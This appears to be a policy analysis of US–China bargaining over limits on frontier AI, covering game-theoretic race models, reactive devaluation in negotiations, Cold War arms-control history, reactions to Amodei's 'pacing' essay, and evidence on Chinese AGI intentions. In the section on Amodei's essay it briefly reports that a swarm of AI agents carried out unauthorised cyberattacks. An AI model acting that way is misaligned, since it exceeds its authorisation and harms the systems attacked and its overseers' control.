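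A deal on frontier limits can survive even if the two states come to agree on the probability of AGI, because they may have different amounts at stake. Suppose A puts the probability at 20% and would lose 300 if B had AGI, after allowing for A's own costs, so it would offer up to 60. B puts the probability at 10% and its loss from giving up AGI at 200, so it needs at least 20. If both revise their estimates to 15%, A will offer up to 45 and B will need at least 30. The window narrows from 40 to 15, but it stays open at any shared probability above zero, because A has more to lose from B's AGI than B has to gain.

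Now suppose A's limit of 60 came from a 30% chance of losing only 200. Once the two states agreed on a probability, A's limit would equal B's cost and they would gain nothing from a deal, because all of the gain had come from their different expectations about AGI.

#### When an offer signals danger

A's eagerness might also persuade B that AGI is dangerous, which would lower B's expected loss from accepting limits. Suppose again that B's 200 consists of a gain of 300 less a harm of 100. If A's offer doubled B's probability of AGI from 10% to 20% but also raised the harm B expected to 220, B's expected loss would fall from 20 (10% of 200) to 16 (20% of 80). B would then accept less than before, even though it thought AGI twice as likely.

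A generous offer from A will raise B's valuation of AGI if B thinks A wants to keep a powerful weapon for itself, but may lower it if B thinks A is afraid that nobody can control the technology. A can convey that fear more easily if it accepts equally strict limits on its own laboratories, since a government that simply wanted the weapon would be reluctant to accept them.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that fear of losing control of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) is rising and makes a moratorium more plausible. Their evidence includes opinion polls and open letters by researchers. Neither is much evidence of how the American or Chinese government would interpret an offer from the other. A also has an obvious motive to exaggerate the danger, so B may discount A's warnings.

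### What published models of an AGI race assume

Most formal models of the race to AGI are of little use for studying these problems, because they assume that both sides have the same payoffs or that each side knows the other's.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, let two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*. Each country compares this harm with the benefit of accelerating while the other is careful:

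benefit = (½ − *x*) × (value of coming first − value of coming second)

Here *x* is a careful country's chance of beating an accelerating one. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and *x* is 20%. The benefit is 0.3 × 80, or 24. If *c* is below 24, both countries accelerate even though they would both prefer to be careful. If *c* is above 24, mutual careful development can last, but so can mutual acceleration. The RAND report also includes a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In that version, cooperation is easier if careful development yields better returns along the way and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round.

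The report assumes that both countries have the same information and perceptions of the benefits and risks, and lists differences in each as subjects for future work. Suppose, using the report's payoffs, that one country thinks the harm *c* is 30 but does not know what its rival thinks. Being careful lowers its payoff by 24 whatever the rival does, and adds back 30 only if the rival is careful too, so it should be careful only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival will be. Both countries might privately put the harm at 30 and prefer mutual caution, yet accelerate because each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other takes the danger less seriously.

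Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two countries have the same payoffs, but acknowledge that this may not be true. They note evidence that the United States may care more about developing frontier models and China more about spreading their use. If so, the two countries might value a limit on frontier development very differently.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China in a series of games. In the simplest game, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other instead. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry worse, while the growing risk of a shared catastrophe could make cooperation possible. These results help explain why two states might want limits, but the terms of a deal also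 depend on what each believes the other would accept.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state is ahead of the other, but an uncontrolled superintelligence imposes the same cost on both. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) likewise gives every participant the same initial cost and the same damage from an accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the racers' symmetric payoffs unchanged. That may be right for a pause without compensation, but if one state would accept 20 to give up the race and the other would pay 60 for it to do so, their payoffs are not symmetric, and a payment could change what each wants to do.

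Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss concessions in *Part III*, the last of three reports on AI chips with built-in processors that could prove how a state was using them. In their model, a state gets a payoff of 1 for keeping an agreement and 0 for either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state will prefer the agreement unless its chance of winning is above 74%. They suggest that if the leading state is not interested in an agreement, the other could offer it concessions.

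Aarne and Petrie do not ask how the other state would know what concessions the leader needed. If the leader has a 65% chance of winning and values winning at 1.5, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.88. That is less than the 1 it would get from joining, so it would join without concessions. If it valued winning at 2, racing would be worth 1.17, and it would need concessions worth at least 0.17. A leader whose true figure was 1.5 would therefore like its rival to think it was 2, and a rival that had heard such claims before might not believe a leader whose true figure was 2. Aarne and Petrie say their results are quite sensitive to this figure, which is the one the leader has most reason to misstate.

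Patell and Guest model a rival that is unsure whether the United States would use powerful AI to threaten its survival. The private information in their model concerns American intentions, not how much either country values AGI, but one of their warnings applies to valuations too. Models of bargaining usually assume that a state's hidden characteristics stay fixed, but governments change their leaders and leaders change their minds. Even if A discovered exactly what B expected from AGI this year, an election or a technical breakthrough might make that information useless.

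In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke explicitly assumes that the parties to an agreement hold similar beliefs. He considers a cap on the computing power used to train AI, agreed by China and the members of NATO, and asks when they should relax it. He assumes that the signatories regard the risk from AI much as governments regarded nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they all expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial, lasting increase in economic growth. He mentions that one could model their beliefs formally, but prefers a qualitative discussion for simplicity.

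Finke assumes a shared view of the risk partly because states willing to negotiate limits would probably be worried about AI. But a sceptical state might negotiate because it thought AGI was a fantasy and hoped to be compensated for giving it up. Its willingness to negotiate would then reflect how little it expected from AGI, and a treaty designed for worried governments might suit it badly.

Finke does allow for some disagreement about risk. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, subject to the signatories' approval. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He also expects governments to revise their views of AI faster than their views on most other subjects. Suppose a sceptical B joined such an agreement at 10% and reached 25% two years later. B would then expect to give up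 much more over the remaining three years than it had expected when it signed, and it would have a motive to claim that circumstances had become extraordinary.

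## Why a rival's proposal or easy acceptance arouses suspicion

If a rival offers generous terms in return for stopping frontier AI development, a sceptical government can wonder what the rival knows. A quick acceptance can raise similar doubts. If the United States proposed frontier limits and China agreed within a week, American officials might look for a flaw in their own proposal.

Reactive devaluation means rating a proposal or concession lower because an adversary offered or accepted it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger introduced the idea in 1988, and Ross returned to it in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995), which appeared in a book on why negotiations fail. People may distrust terms because of who proposed them, think less of a concession once it is on offer, or regret terms that the other side accepted too quickly. The regret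 is arguably a separate phenomenon, since a seller can wish he had asked for more without distrusting the buyer.

### Who proposed the terms

Stillinger and her colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for both superpowers to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and abolish the rest by early in the twenty-first century. The plan resembled one Mikhail Gorbachev had proposed in January 1986. The researchers varied whom they named as the plan's author.

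| Supposed author | Thought the plan favoured the US or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Attributing the proposal to Reagan rather than to the analysts raised support by 10 percentage points, while attributing it to Gorbachev lowered support by 36. Distrust of the adversary seems to have mattered more than loyalty to the president, although support was already 80% with the analysts, so Reagan's name could not have raised it much further.

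Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found the same pattern in a conflict much closer to the people they questioned. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Israeli Jews gave an Israeli peace plan a lower rating when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

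A proposal can also arouse suspicion when it comes from a domestic opponent. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a plan to Israel's dovish government, Jewish hawks and Arab participants each thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. An American senator might distrust limits on AI because a president he considers soft on China had negotiated them.

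A third study examined whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who they think wrote them. This could matter a great deal for limits on frontier AI, because much of the vocabulary is vague. Readers might take "safe and controllable AI" to mean protection against rogue systems if an American laboratory proposed it, and censorship if the Chinese government did.

### When a concession is actually on offer

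In the 1980s, students at Stanford wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. Stillinger and her colleagues described two compromises to them. The university could immediately sell its shares in companies that worked with the South African police or army, or it could set a two-year deadline and sell all the shares if apartheid was still in place then.

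When neither plan seemed imminent, 69% of students thought the immediate partial sale was the bigger concession. This fell to 40% among students told that the university was about to make the partial sale, and rose to 85% among those told that it was about to set the deadline. Students thus tended to think less of whichever plan seemed imminent. In surveys taken before and after the university announced its real policy, the policy was also more popular while it was still hypothetical.

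The concession came from the university in every version, so the university's identity cannot explain these differences. A similar reaction could hinder talks on AI. Chinese negotiators might spend a year asking for access to advanced chips, then decide once Washington agreed that the chips on offer were a minor concession and that the right to rent computing power abroad mattered more.

### When the other side accepts

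The Maoz (2006) experiment in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* is the closest to a case where a rival easily accepts limits on frontier AI. Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had proposed to the Palestinians. Some read that the Palestinians had accepted it, and others that they had rejected it. Those who read that the Palestinians had rejected the concession rated it more highly.

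This effect appeared among doves but not among hawks. That is a problem for anyone trying to win support for an agreement, because doves are the most likely to back one. However, the study compared acceptance with rejection, so it is unclear whether acceptance made the concession less attractive or rejection made it more attractive.

The speed of acceptance matters even without a long-standing conflict. *The Dissatisfaction of Having Your First Offer Accepted* (Galinsky, Seiden and colleagues, 2002) reports that, in imagined scenarios and a simulated negotiation, people whose first offer was accepted immediately were more likely to think about how they could have done better, and were less satisfied as a result. This was true even when their terms were at least as good as those of people who had to haggle.

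Negotiators who regret an offer that was easily accepted may also behave differently next time. *First Offers in Negotiations* discusses this experience as one factor in who makes the opening offer later. A government that regretted proposing a cap on training might leave the next proposal to its rival, which would have the same reason to wait.

Not everyone regrets having an offer accepted easily. Some negotiators may be glad to have avoided an argument, and a diplomat who had spent years trying to get any agreement might well feel the same. Kray and Gelfand, in *Relief versus Regret*, ran three experiments on how the reaction depends on a negotiator's gender and on how clear it is that people are expected to bargain.

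Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, who had little at stake and no intelligence reports to consult. Officials know more, but that doesn't always make them easier to persuade. In a 1962 study, the political scientist Ole Holsti found that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, tended to attribute friendly Soviet behaviour to weakness. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles said he would rather have the men on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

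The Reagan administration's response to Gorbachev's abolition plan was more mixed than the pedestrians' answers. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the plan surprised American officials and divided them for more than a month. Reagan's reply in February 1986 addressed only its first part. Some officials were ready to take the plan seriously even though it came from Gorbachev. Those who weren't had reasons besides its source, since abolishing nuclear weapons would have transformed American defence policy.

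### When suspicion is reasonable

A rival's support for a proposal can be evidence against it. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, points out that someone unsure what a proposal is worth can sensibly take account of who else likes it. The study also considers a motive with the opposite effect. An agreement the rival hates may never be implemented, so the rival's support can make it more valuable.

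If State B accepts limits on frontier AI at once, State A might reasonably conclude that B is giving up little, perhaps because B had no plans to train the models the agreement would ban. B might also know something about the technology that A does not, such as a way to get the same results with less computing power, or it might intend to cheat.

The earlier examples assumed that B would keep its word. If it might not, even a perfectly rational A should think cheating more likely once B accepts. Suppose A offers 30 and there are three kinds of B. A sceptical, honest B accepts because it would lose only 20 from the limits. A convinced, honest B needs at least 50 and refuses. A B that plans to cheat accepts because it will keep developing AI anyway.

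| Kind of B | A's estimate before the offer | Response to 30 | A's estimate after B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, honest | 50% | Accepts | 71% |
| Convinced, honest | 30% | Refuses | 0% |
| Planning to cheat | 20% | Accepts | 29% |

The chance of cheating rises from 20% to 29% because acceptance rules out the convinced B, which would have been honest. If B is honest, its restraint is worth 100 to A, which pays the 30 and loses 40 from its own limits, leaving a gain of 30. If B cheats, A loses 70. A's expected gain after B accepts is only 1.4, and A would be better off without a deal if the chance of cheating were above 30%. If A were slightly more suspicious than is justified, it would withdraw its own offer.

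The pedestrians may also have been reasoning sensibly. Someone who thought a plan like this had an 80% chance of being fair should lower that to 44% on learning that its proposer was five times as likely to propose an unfair plan as a fair one. The survey measured how many people approved of the plan, not how sure each of them was, so this calculation only roughly indicates how strong their distrust would have had to be. But many Americans in 1986 might have distrusted a Soviet leader that much.

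Soviet officials likewise had grounds to assume that an American proposal would favour the United States. Cameron argues that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations used the language of strategic stability while pursuing arms control competitively.

### How to tell bias from inference

Reactive devaluation experiments usually deceive people about who wrote a proposal. The Israelis who disliked their own government's plan were reasoning from what the researchers had falsely told them about its origin, so their lower ratings do not prove that they were irrational.

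Researchers could test how people respond to a rival's proposal when they can check the terms for themselves. If an agreement would close every data centre above a certain size, American analysts could estimate how much computing power each country would lose. Knowing that Beijing had drafted the agreement should not change that estimate, though it might affect their view of whether China would comply. The researchers could ask analysts to rate the terms before and after learning who wrote them, and to explain any change in their ratings.

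Removing an analyst's stated reason for distrusting an agreement can help show whether it is his real reason. If he says he distrusts the agreement because China might hide its data centres, adding inspections that would find them should make him more favourable. If he immediately raises another objection, and then another, he may simply dislike agreements with China. But he could also be learning about the agreement's other faults as he studies it, so a single change of argument proves little.

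Another test for bias is whether an official would become more suspicious of a rival regardless of its answer. In the example above, A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will accept. Acceptance would raise A's suspicion of cheating from 20% to 29%, but refusal would lower it to zero, because only an honest B refuses. Weighted by their probabilities, these two results average to the original 20%, as they must if A reasons consistently. An official who would become more suspicious whether Beijing said yes or no fails this test, because he could have raised his estimate before asking.

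A government could record how its officials judged a rival's proposals and later check whether the proposals were as bad as the officials had thought. This would take years, and the results would cover only the proposals it accepted.

### Why a sincere sceptic may pretend to hesitate

A state that truly expects little from AGI should find limits on frontier AI easy to accept, but accepting them readily may make its rival suspicious. The state then has a reason to hesitate, complain and demand changes it does not care about. This is misrepresentation even if the state does not want larger concessions in return, because it is pretending to value AGI more than it does.

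Suppose a sceptical B would gain 10 from accepting 30. If it accepts at once, there is a 50% chance that A gets nervous and withdraws, so B's expected gain is 5. If it haggles for six months, A feels reassured and goes through with the deal, but there is a 30% chance that A mistakes the haggling for a strong interest in AGI and imposes export controls as well. Haggling is the better choice if these controls would reduce B's payoff by less than about 17.

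If B plans to cheat, it faces a similar decision but has more to gain, because it keeps the whole 30 and gives up nothing. It would rather haggle as long as its loss from the controls would be less than 50.

| Cost of controls to B | Honest sceptic | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 17 | Haggles | Haggles |
| Between about 17 and 50 | Accepts at once | Haggles |
| Above 50 | Accepts at once | Accepts at once |

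A therefore has no reason to be reassured when B haggles. In the middle row, A suspects the wrong kind of state, because the honest one accepts at once while the dishonest one haggles. If A began to trust quick acceptance, the dishonest state would accept quickly too.

Pretending to hesitate also delays the limits. If A believes that B is hesitant, it may decide that B is too interested in AGI to accept any offer A is willing to make, and give up.

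Public complaints may help leaders win domestic support for an agreement. Israeli readers in Maoz's study viewed a concession more favorably when the Palestinians had rejected it, so an American president might find it easier to win support for frontier limits if Beijing complained about them. Chinese leaders could benefit from American complaints in the same way. If both governments wanted the agreement and said so in private, an analyst who took their public complaints as evidence of what either expected from AGI would be misled.

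### The zero option

On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment of American intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled the intermediate-range missiles it had already deployed within reach of the region. The proposal became known as the zero option. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner counts it among the ways the administration adapted to the strength of the antinuclear movement.

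Moscow refused Reagan's proposal, and it had reason to do so even if it trusted him. It would have had to destroy missiles it had already paid for in return for the United States giving up missiles it had not yet deployed in Europe. Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, also thought the proposal was impossible to negotiate. Critics suspected that some officials liked it because a Soviet refusal would make it easier to go ahead with the American deployment.

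The American missiles began to arrive in late 1983. In 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the Soviet ones and dropped his demand that limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative come first. The treaty he and Reagan signed that December went further than the original offer by also covering shorter-range missiles.

Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger warned in April 1987 that removing the missiles could leave Western Europe exposed to the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. Conservative activists accused Reagan of trusting Gorbachev too much. These objections could be read as reactive devaluation, with Americans rejecting their own government's proposal because the Soviets had accepted it, though Nixon and Kissinger gave a military reason.

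The best test of whether Soviet acceptance caused opposition to the treaty is whether the same people changed their minds. Haig opposed the treaty in 1987, but he had disliked the zero option from the start, so Soviet acceptance cannot explain his view. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had championed the zero option in 1981, later supported the treaty, as did Reagan. Much of the opposition therefore came from people who had never liked the idea. Others may have kept quiet about their doubts while a Soviet refusal seemed certain, and spoken up only when they thought the missiles might actually be removed.

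A rival's acceptance can also make a state rethink its own proposal for reasons other than bias or inference. Officials who expect a refusal have little reason to work out what they would have to give up, so acceptance forces them to examine the proposal properly for the first time. Something similar happened when the United States called for very intrusive inspections. After the Soviets agreed in 1987 and wanted similar access to American sites, Washington scaled back its own demands. American officials were reacting to the prospect of inspectors visiting American factories, rather than treating inspections as suspicious because the Soviets had agreed to them.

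Soviet acceptance was also slow and difficult, coming six years after the offer and under a new leader. *Elusive Equality*, a thesis on the history of the treaty, stresses the role of new ideas and personal relationships in Gorbachev's decision to stop pursuing nuclear equality. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, compared with 846 American ones, so anyone who thought Gorbachev's concessions were too good to be true was wrong about at least these missiles.

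A government proposing frontier limits could make the same mistake as the American officials who expected a refusal. It might offer to open all its large data centres to inspectors, confident that its rival would never agree. If the rival did agree, the government might find that its own laboratories and intelligence agencies objected. The rival would then have some reason to doubt every later proposal.

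### Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access to their work, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei considered this urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training.

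Beijing's reaction was hostile. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry saw it as further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised fearmongering and confrontation and said all parties should work together on AI.

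China had grounds to be suspicious of Amodei's safety proposal beyond the fact that an American made it. As Stan notes, Amodei also urged Washington to refuse China powerful chips and the machines that make them, to pursue smugglers, and to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He also called for action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of someone else's. In his essay, he described coordinated pacing as having the advantage that it would not sacrifice the American lead.

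A Chinese official could dislike these terms even while trusting their author. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected in the Global Times that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while restricting its chips, computing power and models to slow it down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research organisation, raised the same difficulty in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States sought it while denying China advanced computing power.

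In the terms of the worked example, Amodei proposed a negative price. B would lose out from the limits and face tighter export controls as well, so it would refuse whether it was sceptical or convinced. The Chinese reaction is therefore poor evidence of how much Beijing values AGI, and an American who cited it as proof that China was determined to win the race would be reading too much into it.

Some of the criticism concerned the source. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. Stan comments that the commerce ministry treated an executive's personal blog post as White House policy. This was a poor inference, because President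 Trump also attacked the idea of slowing down. He called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

Anthropic had already published *2028* (2026) in May, which describes it as essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, so a reader in Beijing could reasonably suspect that the September proposal served the same aim. In November Amodei confirmed that he still wanted both to coordinate with China and to stay ahead of it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restates the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

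People outside China also saw a Cold War strategy in Amodei's writing, which makes his nationality a less likely explanation for why Chinese officials did. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, from the German technology publication The Decoder, had already used almost the same phrase about an earlier essay of his. The American journalist Alex Shultz accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026). In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard, also an American, agreed that the United States could not stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it.

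China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also published a warning about AI the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and called for faster work on a system to manage its security risks. Like Amodei, he combined safety with rivalry, accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. A fair test of reactive devaluation would show Chinese officials Amodei's proposals on evaluators and pacing without the chip restrictions, and attribute them to a Chinese author in half the cases. Without such a comparison, one can say only that the content was enough to explain a refusal and that the source probably made the tone harsher.

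### American reactions to Chinese proposals

American officials have been just as wary of Chinese plans for governing AI. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. The Korea Times reports that Xi has called for a governance framework among developing countries while presenting China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

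The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan recommended countering Chinese influence in international bodies, claiming that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

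The content of China's proposals also matters. Xi's 2023 initiative opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which in practice meant American export controls. Washington would have had to endorse criticism of its own policy to accept the initiative, much as Beijing would have had to accept a permanent American lead to welcome Amodei's plan. An organisation based in Shanghai could also give China more influence over its agenda, so an American objection to the location need not reflect prejudice.

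Kratsios objected to international control of AI regardless of who proposed it, which is some evidence against reactive devaluation. The recommendation to counter Chinese influence is more ambiguous. It rests partly on a claim about what Chinese companies had done, but it could also encourage American diplomats to oppose a sensible technical standard only because a Chinese company had drafted it.

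The United States and China have sometimes accepted each other's proposals. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capabilities, which the United States co-sponsored. Hostility toward the proposing country evidently did not prevent either resolution from passing, though neither required anyone to stop training a model.

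## Whether American and Chinese statements about AGI can be taken at face value

Early in 2025 Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of Chinese science policy, said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, treats the remark as possible evidence that Beijing is not racing to AGI, but three kinds of government could have made it. A sincere sceptic would say it because it was true. A concealer, meaning a state that expects AGI but pretends to be sceptical, would say it to avoid alarming Washington. A government with no settled view might say it because nobody in power objected.

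Suppose an American analyst initially thinks China is equally likely to be a sincere sceptic, a concealer or unsettled. Suppose also that a sincere sceptic and a concealer each have a 90% chance of making a remark like Ding's in a given year, and an unsettled government has a 60% chance. After hearing Ding, the analyst should put the sincere sceptic and the concealer at 37.5% each and the unsettled government at 25%. The remark makes an unsettled government somewhat less likely, but it doesn't help him tell a sincere sceptic from a concealer. To do that, he needs evidence that a concealer would find harder to produce than a sceptic would.

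### Evidence that is harder to fake

The table runs roughly from the easiest evidence to fake to the hardest.

| Evidence | Cost of faking it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches for foreigners | Almost none | Courtesy or propaganda |
| Demands in negotiations | Little, unless the rival agrees to them | Bargaining tactics |
| Instructions to party and state officials | Officials pursue the wrong priorities | Slogans that nobody acts on |
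| Secrecy and travel rules for researchers | Lost contacts and recruits | Guarding commercial secrets |
| Money actually spent | Waste or delay | Demand for ordinary AI products |
| Computing capacity | Waste or delay, and large data centres are hard to hide | Demand for cloud services, or a shortage of chips |

Instructions to officials are better evidence than speeches because officials act on them. If Beijing told its provinces that AI meant factory robots while secretly wanting AGI, the provinces would spend their money on robots instead. But Beijing publishes many of these instructions and knows that foreign analysts read them.

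Secrecy can reveal that a programme exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. Chinese AI laboratories still publish technical reports describing their methods and let anyone download most of their leading models, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. If they suddenly stopped, or if their researchers could no longer travel, an analyst might similarly suspect a secret programme. But a government might also keep its engineers at home to prevent foreign companies from hiring them.

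Observers can use a state's spending and computing capacity to detect overstated AGI expectations more easily than understated ones. A state that was sceptical of AGI but wanted to look convinced would have to buy huge numbers of chips it had little use for, whereas a state hiding high expectations would only have to invest less and accept some delay.

American export controls make this evidence harder to interpret. Suppose the analyst sees that China has not gathered its chips into one enormous cluster for training AI. He thinks a sincere sceptic would go without one 95% of the time and an unsettled government 90% of the time. If chips are plentiful, a concealer might go without one only half the time, because it would be eager to start. If controls keep chips scarce, a concealer might lack the chips to build one, and so might go without one 90% of the time.

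| | After Ding's remark | No large cluster, chips plentiful | No large cluster, chips scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere sceptic | 37.5% | 46% | 39% |
| Concealer | 37.5% | 24% | 37% |
| No settled view | 25% | 29% | 24% |

If chips are plentiful, the missing cluster makes it nearly twice as likely that Beijing sincerely doubts AGI as that it is hiding its belief in it. If chips are scarce, the two explanations are almost equally likely. The percentages are invented, but US export controls probably do weaken the evidence in this way, making it harder for Washington to tell how much Beijing wants the advanced AI that the controls are meant to deny it.

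### The case that China sincerely puts applications first

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the supposed race between the two countries a powerful but misleading narrative, and argues that Chinese strategy prioritizes long-term development. According to Brookings, Chinese companies compete to make their models cheap to run, spread them around the world, and build them into cars, phones and robots. The government's "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, education and health care, and the latest five-year plan makes robots and other "embodied AI" a target industry.

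Chinese companies' efficiency is weak evidence about whether China wants AGI, because learning to train good models with fewer chips also makes AGI cheaper to reach. Brookings also acknowledges that these companies pursued efficiency partly because export controls and smaller budgets forced them to.

Beijing's own restrictions on chips are stronger evidence of what it expects. After the United States relaxed its controls on the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports to help Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within three years would be unlikely to turn away the hardware for building it, though one that expected AGI in fifteen years might, since its own industry could be making better chips by then. The import limits are therefore good evidence that Beijing does not believe AGI is imminent, but not that it lacks a long-term plan to build it.

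ChinaTalk's essay is a debate between two invented characters, a Skeptic who doubts that China is racing to AGI and a Believer who is sure of it. The Skeptic points out that when the industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, it described data centres with 1,024 AI chips, about a hundredth the size of the largest American clusters at the time. The ministry also grouped AGI with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Regulators showed no great hurry either. After Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, it had to wait months for permission to release it to the public.

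### The case for a growing interest in AGI

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, Johnson (2025) argues that applications and AGI are two parts of one plan. Applications bring in money and political support, while frontier research gives the state control of the underlying technology. On this view, pointing to Chinese robots and factory software does not show that Beijing lacks interest in AGI.

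Johnson traces the aim through eight years of documents. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed general AI models and theory among its research targets. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan, and Shanghai divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to seize the opportunity in AI and win the advantage. That August the State Council set targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035 in its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy.

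How to read Chinese statements about AGI depends heavily on how one translates 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for it, which can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Politburo used the term in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. A couple of months later the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, explained that general-purpose AI could do many tasks, unlike specialised AI, and was still in its early stages. In a ChinaTalk dialogue, the Skeptic thinks this clarified what the Politburo had meant. The Believer replies that everyone was discussing human-level AI in early 2023, so the leaders must have had it in mind too.

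Johnson's argument is strongest for the local governments that paid for research under the AGI label, and weaker for the national leadership. He says Xi's 2018 speech on AI presupposed an AGI ambition "even if the term itself was not used". He also counts the "AI+" plan's targets for AI agents and large models as targets for "applied AGI", although a government could want such agents and models without expecting machines to equal people at most intellectual work.

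He also treats a statement by Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, as a sign of what the party-state now believes. Wu called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, but his company sells computing power, so he has a commercial reason to say so. Chinese officials made a similar mistake about an American executive when they read Amodei's essay as White House policy.

### The case that China has no settled view

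ChinaTalk finds the Skeptic's argument stronger, but adds that asking whether "China" is racing to AGI wrongly treats the country as a single actor. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, has said that AGI is its destination. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. But Baidu's Robin Li thinks that today's best models are far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there. The investor Allen Zhu used to dismiss believers in AGI as delusional, then said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it.

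ChinaTalk's evidence dates from early 2025, and company heads have since become more outspoken. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in 2026 that Liang and Tang Jie, a founder of the AI company Zhipu, had recently spoken publicly about AGI and the need for safety evaluation.

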